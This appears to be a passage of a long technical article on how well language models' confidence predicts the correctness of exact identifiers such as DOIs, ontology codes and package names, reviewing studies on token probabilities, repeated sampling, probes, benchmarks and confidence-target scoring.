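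A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has written an answer. This requires an estimate of how likely its answer is to end up in the "Paris" group. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates throughout the answer, the adjustment takes only a small extra calculation.

They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated if the questions resemble its training data and it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to be able to identify the correct one.

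### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems and the other two factual questions. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. Larger models got more answers right than small ones but were no better calibrated. A small base model may therefore give useful probabilities for exact strings even if it gets few of them right.

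The researchers also tested the condition directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a mathematics question alone, what answers the model would give. The better these predictions were, the better calibrated the model was. However, the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of those with poor predictions involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning.

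### Training for right answers

Most people use models that have had further training, and many of these were badly calibrated in tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, usually overconfident. The base version of one Mistral model and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also had preference training to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, was much worse, which suggests that preference training contributed to the problem. The theory covers the first two versions because they learned by predicting text. It doesn't cover preference training or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but it doesn't prove that these methods must cause miscalibration either.

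*Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives a reason why rewards would have this effect. Suppose one code has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that gives each code with those probabilities is calibrated and will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the first code will be right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 100%, even when there is good reason to doubt it.

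Other experiments fit this account. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a common form of reinforcement learning made a Llama model assign higher probabilities to the responses it generated. Correct responses still had higher probabilities on average than incorrect ones, so the probabilities remained of some use in telling them apart. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reports that such training concentrates the model's final probabilities so heavily that drawing more varied samples becomes less useful.

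*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added a training reward for accurate confidence and improved calibration without losing much accuracy. But the models learned to write their confidence as a number, so the result doesn't show that their answer-token probabilities became reliable.

### When a model reasons first

Step-by-step reasoning violates the theory's condition because the model often can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

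*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that agreement between reasoned answers was well calibrated on science and mathematics questions. The method may explain part of the difference. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers had models judge each option separately as right or wrong, which leaves only two groups. Their main comparison also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when confidence is consistently too low.

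Token probabilities proved much less reliable. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, so their confidence differed little between easy and hard questions. Two families of reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral, did the same. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning and spread their probability more widely.

That advantage may not extend to answers a model has to produce itself. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B on hard arithmetic. It got 81% of the answers right, and its answer tokens had an expected calibration error of 0.19, about what it would be if the model had given every answer a probability of almost 1. Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower error than averaging over the answer alone for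 all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

A reasoning model may write an identifier it has only partly memorized in its reasoning and then repeat it in its answer. The token probabilities in the answer would then mostly measure how reliably the model copies its own text. The useful probabilities are those from the first time it wrote the identifier, which an interface that hides the reasoning won't show.

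### Applying the theory to identifiers

None of the four datasets used by Nakkiran and colleagues contains identifiers, so the following is an inference from their theory. Identifiers are naturally grouped by exact match, which puts each distinct string in its own group. If the model writes only the identifier, a group's probability is the probability of its string, so there is no need to estimate it from 50 samples.

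Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely string. Suppose a code can start with 000 (55%) or 001 (45%), and the best continuation has a probability of 30% after 000 and 90% after 001. Deterministic decoding then gives a string with a probability of about 17% and misses one with about 41%. The theory concerns the most likely string, so it doesn't directly cover the one the model gave.

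A base model should meet the condition for a *memorised* code, because it can predict from the question that it will almost always give one particular string. If it were often wrong when this confident, lowering its confidence would have reduced its training loss.

The condition is less certain for a half-remembered code. Suppose the model gives one code half the time and divides the rest among the codes of related terms. It does no reasoning between the question and the code, so it can plausibly predict this split in advance. But it chooses between the codes only when it reaches the middle digits, and it may join part of one code to part of another. The add-on test could measure whether a model can anticipate such mixtures.

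For an unseen code, a model only has to predict that no string will get much probability. That seems easy if the model can recognise that it has never seen the code, and harder if the term is familiar. Bombieri and colleagues found that weaker models often gave popular codes instead, which could put too much probability on a wrong string.

Further training may teach a model to leave an unseen code blank, but not dependably. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had to supply bibliographic details for 50 publications. It left the DOI blank for 38 and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs did not resolve, and four belonged to other records.

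A model calibrated across a whole test could still assign probabilities that are too low for codes it partly remembers and too high for codes it has never seen. The theory also requires test questions to resemble the training data, and a test that asks about every code once doesn't meet that requirement. Questions about a library's latest version don't meet it either, because the right answer may have changed after training.

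### Measurements on API names, references and dates

No published study seems to have compared string probability with accuracy for DOIs, version numbers or ontology codes. The closest evidence concerns API names, the names programmers use to call functions in other people's software. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) set 622 short programming tasks, each requiring a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.7% of the functions that appeared more than 100 times in a large public collection of code, but 38.6% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

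One study measured a model's confidence in a function call by the lowest token probability in the function's name. Across several models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid, and the relationship was strong enough that the researchers used the score to decide when a model should consult documentation. They preferred the minimum to the mean because it reflects even a single low-probability token.

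These results may not carry over to arbitrary codes, because a model can sometimes work out a meaningful name such as `delete_message`. A call could also fail because of a wrong argument, which confidence in the name doesn't cover. Because the comparison pooled common and rare functions, some of the relationship may just reflect the difference between them.

Obeso and colleagues tested a wider range of details, including names, dates and citations. A language model with web search labelled each detail as supported or not, and its labels matched a human checker's in 84% of 50 cases. The table gives the AUROC for token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

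| Text | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Long factual answers | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The scores may be lower in long answers because a model has more freedom over what to mention. If a user asks for any paper on a subject, the model may split probability among several real ones, so low token probabilities would reflect that choice as well as any uncertainty about the details. String probability should therefore be more informative when the prompt specifies the paper and asks only for its DOI. Detectors trained on the models' internal activity did better on long answers, with AUROCs of at least 0.85.

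### Reading and rescaling the number

A token probability also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. After a bare question, the answers had a mean length-normalised probability of 0.149 and an AUROC of 0.568. After the prompt that originally produced the answers, these rose to 0.732 and 0.757. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction.

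The prompt can therefore determine whether token probabilities look better or worse than the confidence a model states in words. That stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 for the same answers. On multiple-choice questions, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found the two about equally well calibrated, though token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. Someone checking a URL should save the token probabilities when the model writes it, because feeding the URL back in later with a different prompt can give a very different score.

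If the probabilities are too high but still tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, a set of checked answers can be used to correct them. Ma and colleagues fitted a curve from token probability to accuracy and greatly reduced the calibration error, often with as few as 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B on hard arithmetic, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer tokens fell from 0.62 to 0.06.

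The corrections often failed on other questions or models. A curve fitted to Llama's answers on the hard problems increased its ECE on easier ones by 0.19, and a curve fitted to a Qwen model increased Llama's ECE on those easier problems by 0.46. A correction for ontology codes would therefore need checked answers from the same model and vocabulary, with a similar mix of common and rare codes. Fifty examples may be too few for rare codes, since a sample that size might contain no right answers.

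## Asking the model, or sampling it again

When token probabilities are hidden or unreliable, a user can instead use *claim-level confidence*, a single number for the whole answer. The user can get this number by asking the model for it, sampling the model repeatedly or reading its internal activity.

A question that asks a model for its confidence in an identifier should name both the string and the thing it is supposed to identify. Otherwise, if the model answers "ataxia is a loss of coordination, HP:0001251" with 90% confidence, the 90% could refer to either the definition or the code.

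| Method | Extra cost per identifier | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a percentage | A few tokens | Confident mistakes |
| Ask in a new conversation whether the string is right | One short call, or several to get a rate | Inventions that sound real |
| Sample again and count agreement | Usually 3 to 50 more answers | A wrong string the model always gives |
| Ask side questions and compare the answers | Several answers, plus the comparisons | Inventions that resemble something real |
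| Train a probe on internal activity | Almost nothing, after labelling thousands of examples | Kinds of identifier missing from its training |

### Asking whether the string is right

Having the model write a percentage beside its answer is the method that takes the least computation. Kim and Kang reported an AUROC of about 0.70 for stated confidence, but their questions didn't ask for identifiers. Nobody seems to have published the same test for DOIs, ontology codes or version numbers. Researchers working on identifiers have mostly asked yes-or-no questions instead.

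Spracklen and colleagues gave four models, all now old, a mix of real and invented package names that models had produced, and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo did best. Its precision (the share of its verdicts that were correct) and recall (the share of cases it caught) were both 89% for names it had produced itself. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder scored around 80%. CodeLlama called most names valid, and its recall was only 60%.

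A warning from such a check is less reliable in ordinary use, where invented names are rare. Suppose a model judges 89% of both real and invented names correctly, and 36 of every 1,000 names it gives are invented, which was GPT-4 Turbo's rate in the same study. It would flag 32 of the 36 invented names, but also about 106 real ones, so only 23% of its warnings would be correct. Its approvals would be more reliable, since only about 4 of the 862 names it passed would be invented.

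Spracklen and colleagues also had two models check the package names they generated and try again, up to five times, when they judged a name invalid. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 13.0%, and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 25.5%. CodeLlama's small gain is consistent with its poor detection of invalid names. DeepSeek Coder's limited gain is harder to explain, but a model can detect an invalid name and still fail to produce a valid one.

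The question in this test covers only whether an identifier exists, so it wouldn't catch a real identifier attached to the wrong item. For an ontology code, a better question would be "Is HP:0001251 the code for ataxia?"

These results may be weak evidence about current models. Churilov ran the same coding prompts on five models in 2026, but took one answer per prompt and didn't ask the models to judge the names.

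Asking a model whether a string is correct works much less well when the string is in a long answer. Obeso and colleagues had two Llama models judge whether sentences from their own earlier answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers and 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. The researchers gave the models the whole conversation, because a sentence from a long answer may make no sense alone. An identifier and its description usually make sense without the rest of the answer, so a user can ask about each pair separately.

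### Asking side questions

Someone who has read a paper can usually say who wrote it. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to detect invented titles. It compares the method to detectives interviewing witnesses separately and checking whether their stories match.

They had each of six models list five references on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as real if a Bing search for the exact title found anything. By this test, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented. The researchers then checked each title in two ways:

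- **Direct questions.** They asked the model whether the reference existed, using three different prompts and ten samples of each. The score was the share of answers that said yes.
- **Indirect questions.** They asked for the authors in three separate conversations. The same model then estimated how far the lists of names overlapped, and the average overlap was the score.

For GPT-4, the best direct question had an AUROC of 0.887 and the indirect question 0.878. Indirect questions did better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the two gave the best result for every model. Neither type of question worked well on the smallest Llama model. Agrawal and colleagues did not assume that the scores were calibrated.

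Running every check on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 at 2023 prices, or seven cents a title. The researchers called the methods impractically expensive and said a publication index would be more accurate if the only goal were to find bad references.

Asking a model who wrote a reference, to check whether the reference is real, fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it was asked who wrote it, it named Hillier and Lieberman, because the title suggested their real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. A real paper can also look invented, since a model may remember that the paper exists but not who wrote it.

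Side questions that test the string itself are hard to find for most identifiers. Asking for a paper's authors tests whether the paper exists, but it wouldn't catch a wrong DOI for a real paper. Asking what ataxia means doesn't test its code, HP:0001251, because the model can answer from the word alone. Asking what HP:0001251 stands for does depend on the code, but GPT-4o could rarely answer such questions.

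### Counting agreement

*Sampling agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give the same identifier. If a model answers without reasoning, and the software samples from its probabilities unchanged (a temperature of 1), this is just an estimate of string probability. For a string with probability *p* and *n* samples, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model has a 50% chance of producing a given string, an estimate of that probability from ten samples has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Multiplying the token probabilities in a single answer would give that probability exactly. Sampling is more useful when the interface doesn't provide token probabilities, or when the model reasons before answering and different reasoning can lead to different answers.

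Researchers often use another model to group sampled answers that mean the same thing. When the answers are identifiers, a program can compare the strings instead, after allowing for any spellings that the registry treats as equivalent. Grouping identifiers by meaning might wrongly count two different codes for the same term as agreement.

Bombieri and colleagues tested whether stable answers were a sign of memorised codes. From each of their 50 popularity groups, for both the Gene Ontology (GO) and ICD-10, they took 20 terms and asked for the codes in three ways:

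1. They asked the same question ten times at temperature 0 (deterministic decoding).
2. They asked it at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, so that the sampling became steadily more random.
3. They asked it in English, Italian, German, French and Spanish, leaving the term itself in English.

They scored each term's *prediction invariance* as

$$PI = 1-\frac{U-1}{M-1}$$

where *M* is the number of times they asked and *U* is the number of different answers. The score is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if all of them differ. The table gives the rank correlation between a group's average invariance and its accuracy.

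| Model | GO, temperatures | GO, languages | ICD-10, temperatures | ICD-10, languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.813 | 0.743 | 0.700 | 0.535 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.795 | 0.581 | 0.613 | 0.609 |

When asked the same question repeatedly at temperature 0, the models gave nearly the same answer every time, whether it was right or wrong. Consistency didn't correlate with accuracy for any of them, so someone who sets the temperature to 0 for reliability can't take identical answers as confirmation.

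The other correlations are high, but they compare group averages. Popular codes get answers that are both more stable and more accurate, so these correlations don't show whether agreement separates right answers from wrong ones among codes of similar popularity.

The invariance score also discards useful information about how often each code appears. If the 11 temperatures produce two codes, the score is 0.9 whether the split is ten to one or six to five. Sampling agreement would be 91% in the first case and 55% in the second.

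### Invented packages recur, invented references mostly don't

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The model repeated the invented name in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%.

A rule that accepted only names the model gave every time would have removed more than half of these invented names. The rest would have passed with the highest possible confidence. The researchers didn't repeat the test with prompts that had produced real names, so their results don't show how many real names the rule would reject.

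The evidence on references is more encouraging. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, for references in four academic fields and ran each prompt three times. When a model gave a reference in only one run, a program could match it to a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the reference appeared in two or three runs.

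Agreement between models gave a similar result. Titles that only one model gave were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for those from two models and 95.6% for those from three or more.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well agreement predicts that a reference is real. Naser's program counted a reference as hallucinated if its title, authors and year didn't match a database record closely enough. But 58.3% of the references it rejected were near matches, and when Naser had another model check a sample of 75 near matches on the web, it found that 71 were real papers. If a model cites a real paper but words its title differently each time, each version may fail to match the database and also appear only once. Such papers would lower the measured success rate of references that appeared only once.

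The prompts were also open-ended, so a real paper could appear only once because the model listed other real papers in the next run. The matching score didn't include the DOI. A reference that appears in all three runs may well be a real paper, but how often the same DOI appears with it has to be counted separately.

Invented titles may vary more than invented package names because they are longer. A given subject allows many plausible titles, but a package that does a given job often has only one or two obvious names.

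### Why a wrong string can win the vote

Different models can invent the same package name because they follow the same naming conventions. Naser argues that this is unlikely for references, because nothing in the training data anchors an invented one. The five models in Churilov's study all invented 104 of the same package names, which account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages (42%). Many invented names are therefore ones that another model would also produce. A vote between the models wouldn't necessarily fail that often, though, because they didn't always give these names in answer to the same prompt.

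Ember, a framework for building web applications, is an example. Its modules have names such as `@ember/service`, which look like npm package names. Programmers can import these modules but can't install them separately, because Ember includes them in its main package. Models extend the naming pattern and present these modules as packages to install. Churilov also suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, which several models then learn.

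Agreement between models may have become less informative as models have improved. In the 2024 test, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. In 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 different names, of which 344 came from both models. The two studies used different models and methods, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

When Spracklen and colleagues also restricted sampling to the more probable tokens, the rate of invented package names rose slightly. It should have fallen if the inventions came from unlucky draws, so this result suggests that the invented name is often the model's most likely output. Sampling agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and a strong naming convention can concentrate them on a package that doesn't exist.

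Repeated sampling should work best on arbitrary codes, which give a model no convention to follow beyond the format. If the model has learned nothing about the digits, its guesses should differ, and low agreement among them will correctly indicate uncertainty.

But a model can also guess the same few familiar codes for many different terms. Pythia-12B repeated popular codes most on Uberon, the animal anatomy vocabulary, where it gave only 30 different codes for 15,543 terms and got essentially none right. GPT-4 gave 2,971 different codes for the same terms.

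Bombieri and colleagues collected those answers at temperature 0, so the answers don't show how often each code would recur in random samples. An easy control would be to ask the model for the codes of made-up terms as well. Any code that keeps appearing for terms that don't exist is one of the model's defaults, and agreement on it should not count as evidence that it is correct.

### Training a probe

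As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads them and estimates whether the model's answer is wrong. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Here **h***ᵢ* is the list of activations at token *i*, the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples, and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Obeso and colleagues give a name, date or citation the highest score of any of its tokens, so one doubtful token is enough to raise a warning.

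Researchers trained probes on about 25,000 answers, some of them to prompts that asked for references. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Sampling ten continuations and grouping them by meaning reached 0.71. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of the correct details, the better probe catches 72% of the wrong ones.

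The labels limit how much we can conclude from these scores. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the model that supplied the labels found 80.6% of them, but also flagged 15.8% of the details the researchers hadn't changed.

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway, but commercial interfaces rarely give access to them. Changing the model's weights can also make its answers worse. In one version, the modified Llama 3.1 8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original. Training it to stay close to the original's output removed this problem and hardly affected detection.

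Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B in the middle of doubtful answers to hard factual questions. The model then attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and 50.4% of its attempted answers were right, up from 27.9%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 55% to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. Losing half of the right answers might be acceptable for an identifier that an agent can look up, since each lost answer leads only to an unnecessary search.

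### A probe for DOIs

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of a probe on an exact identifier. They had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, write references on 50 computer science topics, and trained separate linear probes for the authors, title, venue, year and DOI. They tested the probes on topics left out of the training data, and the DOI probe had an AUROC of about 0.88.

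A probe trained on one part of a reference performed close to chance on the others, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.59. A probe that recognises invented titles therefore can't be expected to recognise wrong DOIs, even in the same references. Obeso and colleagues found similar accuracy across people, dates and organisations, but they trained one probe on all of these at once. A probe for ontology codes or version numbers would probably need labelled examples of them in its training data.

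The labels behind the DOI result may partly reflect whether a DOI exists rather than whether it belongs to the paper, in which case the probe could miss misassigned DOIs. When Chen and colleagues asked for 15 references at a time, they marked 53.5% of the DOIs as right but only 40.2% of the titles, so at least 13% of the references had a "right" DOI beside a wrong title.

The probe's score also stayed close to 0.88 from the model's early layers to its last. A model has done little processing by its early layers, so the probe may be relying partly on how the DOI looks, such as its publisher's prefix. The researchers took the activations while the model read a finished reference, not while it was writing one. The probe can still be useful for checking finished references, but it doesn't show that the model had any sign of the error before it wrote the DOI.

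### Knowing, and recognising what looks real

Some of this evidence suggests that models have information about their own errors that doesn't show in their answers. GPT-4 invented almost half of its references in the 2023 test, yet could sort the real ones from the invented ones fairly well when asked. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that models invent references at least partly because of how they generate text, rather than because of what they have learned.

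On long answers, the probes did far better than asking the model, which supports this too, although the two tests scored slightly different things. A probe has the advantage of labelled training data, but Obeso and colleagues also trained the models to answer the question using similar labels, and the models improved only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that a different form of training might have worked better. Chen and colleagues add some causal evidence. The model made more errors when they amplified a small set of neurons linked to citation errors, and fewer when they suppressed them.

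It is less clear that models are detecting their own uncertainty. GPT-4 Turbo judged other models' package names slightly better than its own, at 91% against 89%. Probes trained on one model's answers usually detected errors in another model's answers with an AUROC within 0.04 of their score on the first. Naser built a classifier that used no language model, only features of the reference's text such as the number of authors and the year. Its average AUROC was 0.83 on references from models not included in its training data.

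Much of what these methods detect may therefore be whether a string looks real. Factual knowledge also seems to help, because probes on larger models were better at judging every model's answers. Models trained on similar text would share much of that knowledge.

Either ability is enough to catch absurd inventions. A sense of what looks real doesn't help catch a real code assigned to the wrong item, or an invented package name that follows every convention, and people are also most likely to miss these errors.

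Ontology codes would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could pair each term's correct code with another real code of the same format and similar popularity, then see whether a probe, or the model when asked directly, can identify the correct one. The appearance of the codes would not help to tell them apart, so a score well above chance would have to come from knowledge of which code belongs to the term.

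## Scoring identifiers against ordinary factual questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. Of these, 800 ask for semantic claims, such as what a library does, and 200 ask for identifiers.

| Answers | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic claims | 800 | 760 | 95% | −5 points |
| Identifiers | 200 | 140 | 70% | +20 points |
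| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

The model is slightly underconfident about semantic claims and badly overconfident about identifiers. Because there are four times as many semantic claims, the two errors cancel, and the expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole set is zero. But someone who sees "90%" beside a DOI will expect one in ten such DOIs to be wrong, when three in ten are.

Rescaling the confidence with a curve fitted to all 1,000 answers wouldn't help, because the curve would map 90% to 90%. The match between confidence and accuracy would also disappear if half of an agent's questions asked for identifiers, since the model's confidence would still be 90% but its accuracy would be only 82.5%.

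### Asking two questions about the same thing

If identifier questions and ordinary factual questions cover different entities, comparing the scores could be misleading, because the identifiers might belong to more obscure entities. A paired test avoids this by including both kinds of question about each entity.

| Entity | Semantic question | Identifier question |
|---|---|---|
| Ataxia | What is ataxia? | What is its code in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)? |
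| A named paper | What was its main finding? | What is its DOI? |
| A Python library | What is it for? | What was its newest release on 1 January 2025? |

The date in the last question stops the right answer from changing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, has a similar rule for its questions about remembered facts. The semantic question must also require some knowledge. A model can explain "decreased reflexes" from the words alone, so that entry would make a poor pair.

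The test could then run in three steps:

1. Ask the two questions in separate conversations, and tell the model to answer even if it is unsure.
2. Ask how likely each answer is to be right, using the same words both times. String probability would be unfair to semantic claims, which have many wordings.
3. Ask both questions again, this time allowing the model to abstain.

The first two steps give an accuracy and a confidence for every entity, including those for which the model would otherwise decline to answer. The third step shows which answers it would have withheld.

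Identifier questions and ordinary factual questions must come with the same instructions, because small changes in wording can have large effects. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 trivia questions. When the prompt told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. People often ask for "just the code" when they want an identifier, and a tester could mistake the effect of that phrase for a difference in what the model knows.

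For entity *i*, let *p* be the confidence and *y* the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), with *I* for the identifier question and *S* for the semantic one. The difference in overconfidence across *n* pairs is

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[(p_i^{I}-y_i^{I})-(p_i^{S}-y_i^{S})\Bigr]$$

In the opening example, *D* would be 25 percentage points. A test of 200 pairs would estimate it with a standard error of about 3.6 points, if the model's success on one question in a pair were unrelated to its success on the other. Because *D* is an average, overconfidence on some identifiers can cancel underconfidence on others. The tester should therefore also compare ECE and AUROC for the two kinds of question, within bands based on how often the identifier appears beside its name.

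Pairing doesn't remove every difference in frequency, since a well-known disease can have a rare code. A gap between the two questions could therefore come from the code's rarity rather than the need for an exact string. Comparing identifiers with semantic facts that appear about equally often, even if they concern different entities, would help separate the two explanations.

### Marking the answers

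Before comparing answers, a tester has to *canonicalise* them, or put equivalent answers into one form. For ordinary questions, Nakkiran and colleagues had a model strip each answer to its core, expand abbreviations, write numbers as digits and put dates in a standard format. The grading prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts "Everest" for "Mount Everest" and ignores phrases such as "I think".

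These rules would cause errors if applied to identifiers. Expanding abbreviations would turn the gene symbol TP53 into the name of a protein. Treating a version as a decimal number would make 1.10 the same as 1.1, although they are different releases. A grader that accepts slightly different names might also accept a package that doesn't exist. The only safe changes are those the registry allows, such as ignoring case in a DOI. A program can then compare the strings.

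*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that, for semantic answers, exact comparison can reject a valid answer that is missing from the list of accepted ones. Moon checked 60 replies on which a language-model grader and a string-matching program disagreed. The grader matched the final labels on 86.7% of them and the program on 10%. A person should therefore check a sample of the grading for each kind of question. Otherwise, using a lenient grader for semantic claims and a strict one for identifiers could make calibration appear to differ between them when it doesn't.

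The tester should use the registry to sort wrong identifiers into fabricated, misassigned and out-of-date ones. It is worth calculating separate AUROCs for right answers against fabricated strings and against misassigned ones, because a method that only recognises realistic strings could do well on the first alone.

The results should include the share of questions attempted, the accuracy on those attempts and the accuracy over all questions. An abstention isn't the same as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence, and dropping abstentions would make a model look better if it had declined the hardest questions. The tester also has to define abstention. Moon's language-model grader classed 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for a refusal in the first sentence found only 1%. For identifiers, a reply with no string in it can count as an abstention. "HP:0001251,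 but I'm not sure" is an answer, and the doubt should be recorded as lower confidence.

### The nearest published results

No published study seems to have compared calibration on paired identifier and ordinary factual questions. Hier and colleagues made a similar comparison, scoring both the term and the code for 1,820 phrases, but they tested accuracy rather than calibration. The best current evidence on abstention comes from benchmarks of short factual questions.

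Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

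$$100\times\frac{\text{correct}-\text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right, more than Claude's 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with a score of 44.

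The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table shows two leading models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November 2026. The approximate figures are calculated from the published scores and rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
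| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini. Models have clearly become much better at this test in a year, but they still differ greatly in how readily they abstain.

These results can't replace a test of identifiers. Many of the answers are exact, such as dates and measurements. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one question about the year in which a philosopher introduced a phrase. But a year has far fewer plausible alternatives than a seven-digit code. Jackson and colleagues also excluded questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where such references are part of the subject. That rule probably removes most questions about DOIs. The leaderboard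 gives results by field and programming language, but not by type of answer.

The marking is also too generous for identifiers. When the answer is 24.8, the benchmark classes "25" as partially correct and does not penalize the model. If it treated OpenCV 4.8.0 the same way when the right version was 4.8.0.74, the score would not reflect the failed installation.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) has 1,000 short questions, cleaned up from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, and also tests models without tools. The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* accepts only answers found in Wikipedia, which excludes most hashes and ontology codes.

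### Scoring with a confidence target

Calibration error alone doesn't measure how often a model misleads people. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that gave a wrong code every time with 0% confidence would have an expected calibration error of zero. Users who ignored the low confidence would still end up with wrong codes.

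In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that a test should state a *confidence target*, *t*, in each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*, so the model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the target. A target of 0 gives ordinary accuracy, and 0.5 gives a one-point penalty, as in AA-Omniscience. At 0.75 the penalty is three points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives two), and at 0.9 it is nine.

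With a target of 0.9, a correct identifier earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. An identifier with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2, so the model should abstain. Under plain accuracy, the same identifier has an expected score of 0.7 and abstaining still scores 0, so the model should answer. Even a random guess among 19,000 Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) codes has a slightly higher expected accuracy than a blank.

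The next table shows both scores for the 1,000 questions from the opening example. In the last row, the model can partly distinguish wrong identifiers from correct ones. It withholds 80 identifiers, including 58 of the 60 wrong ones.

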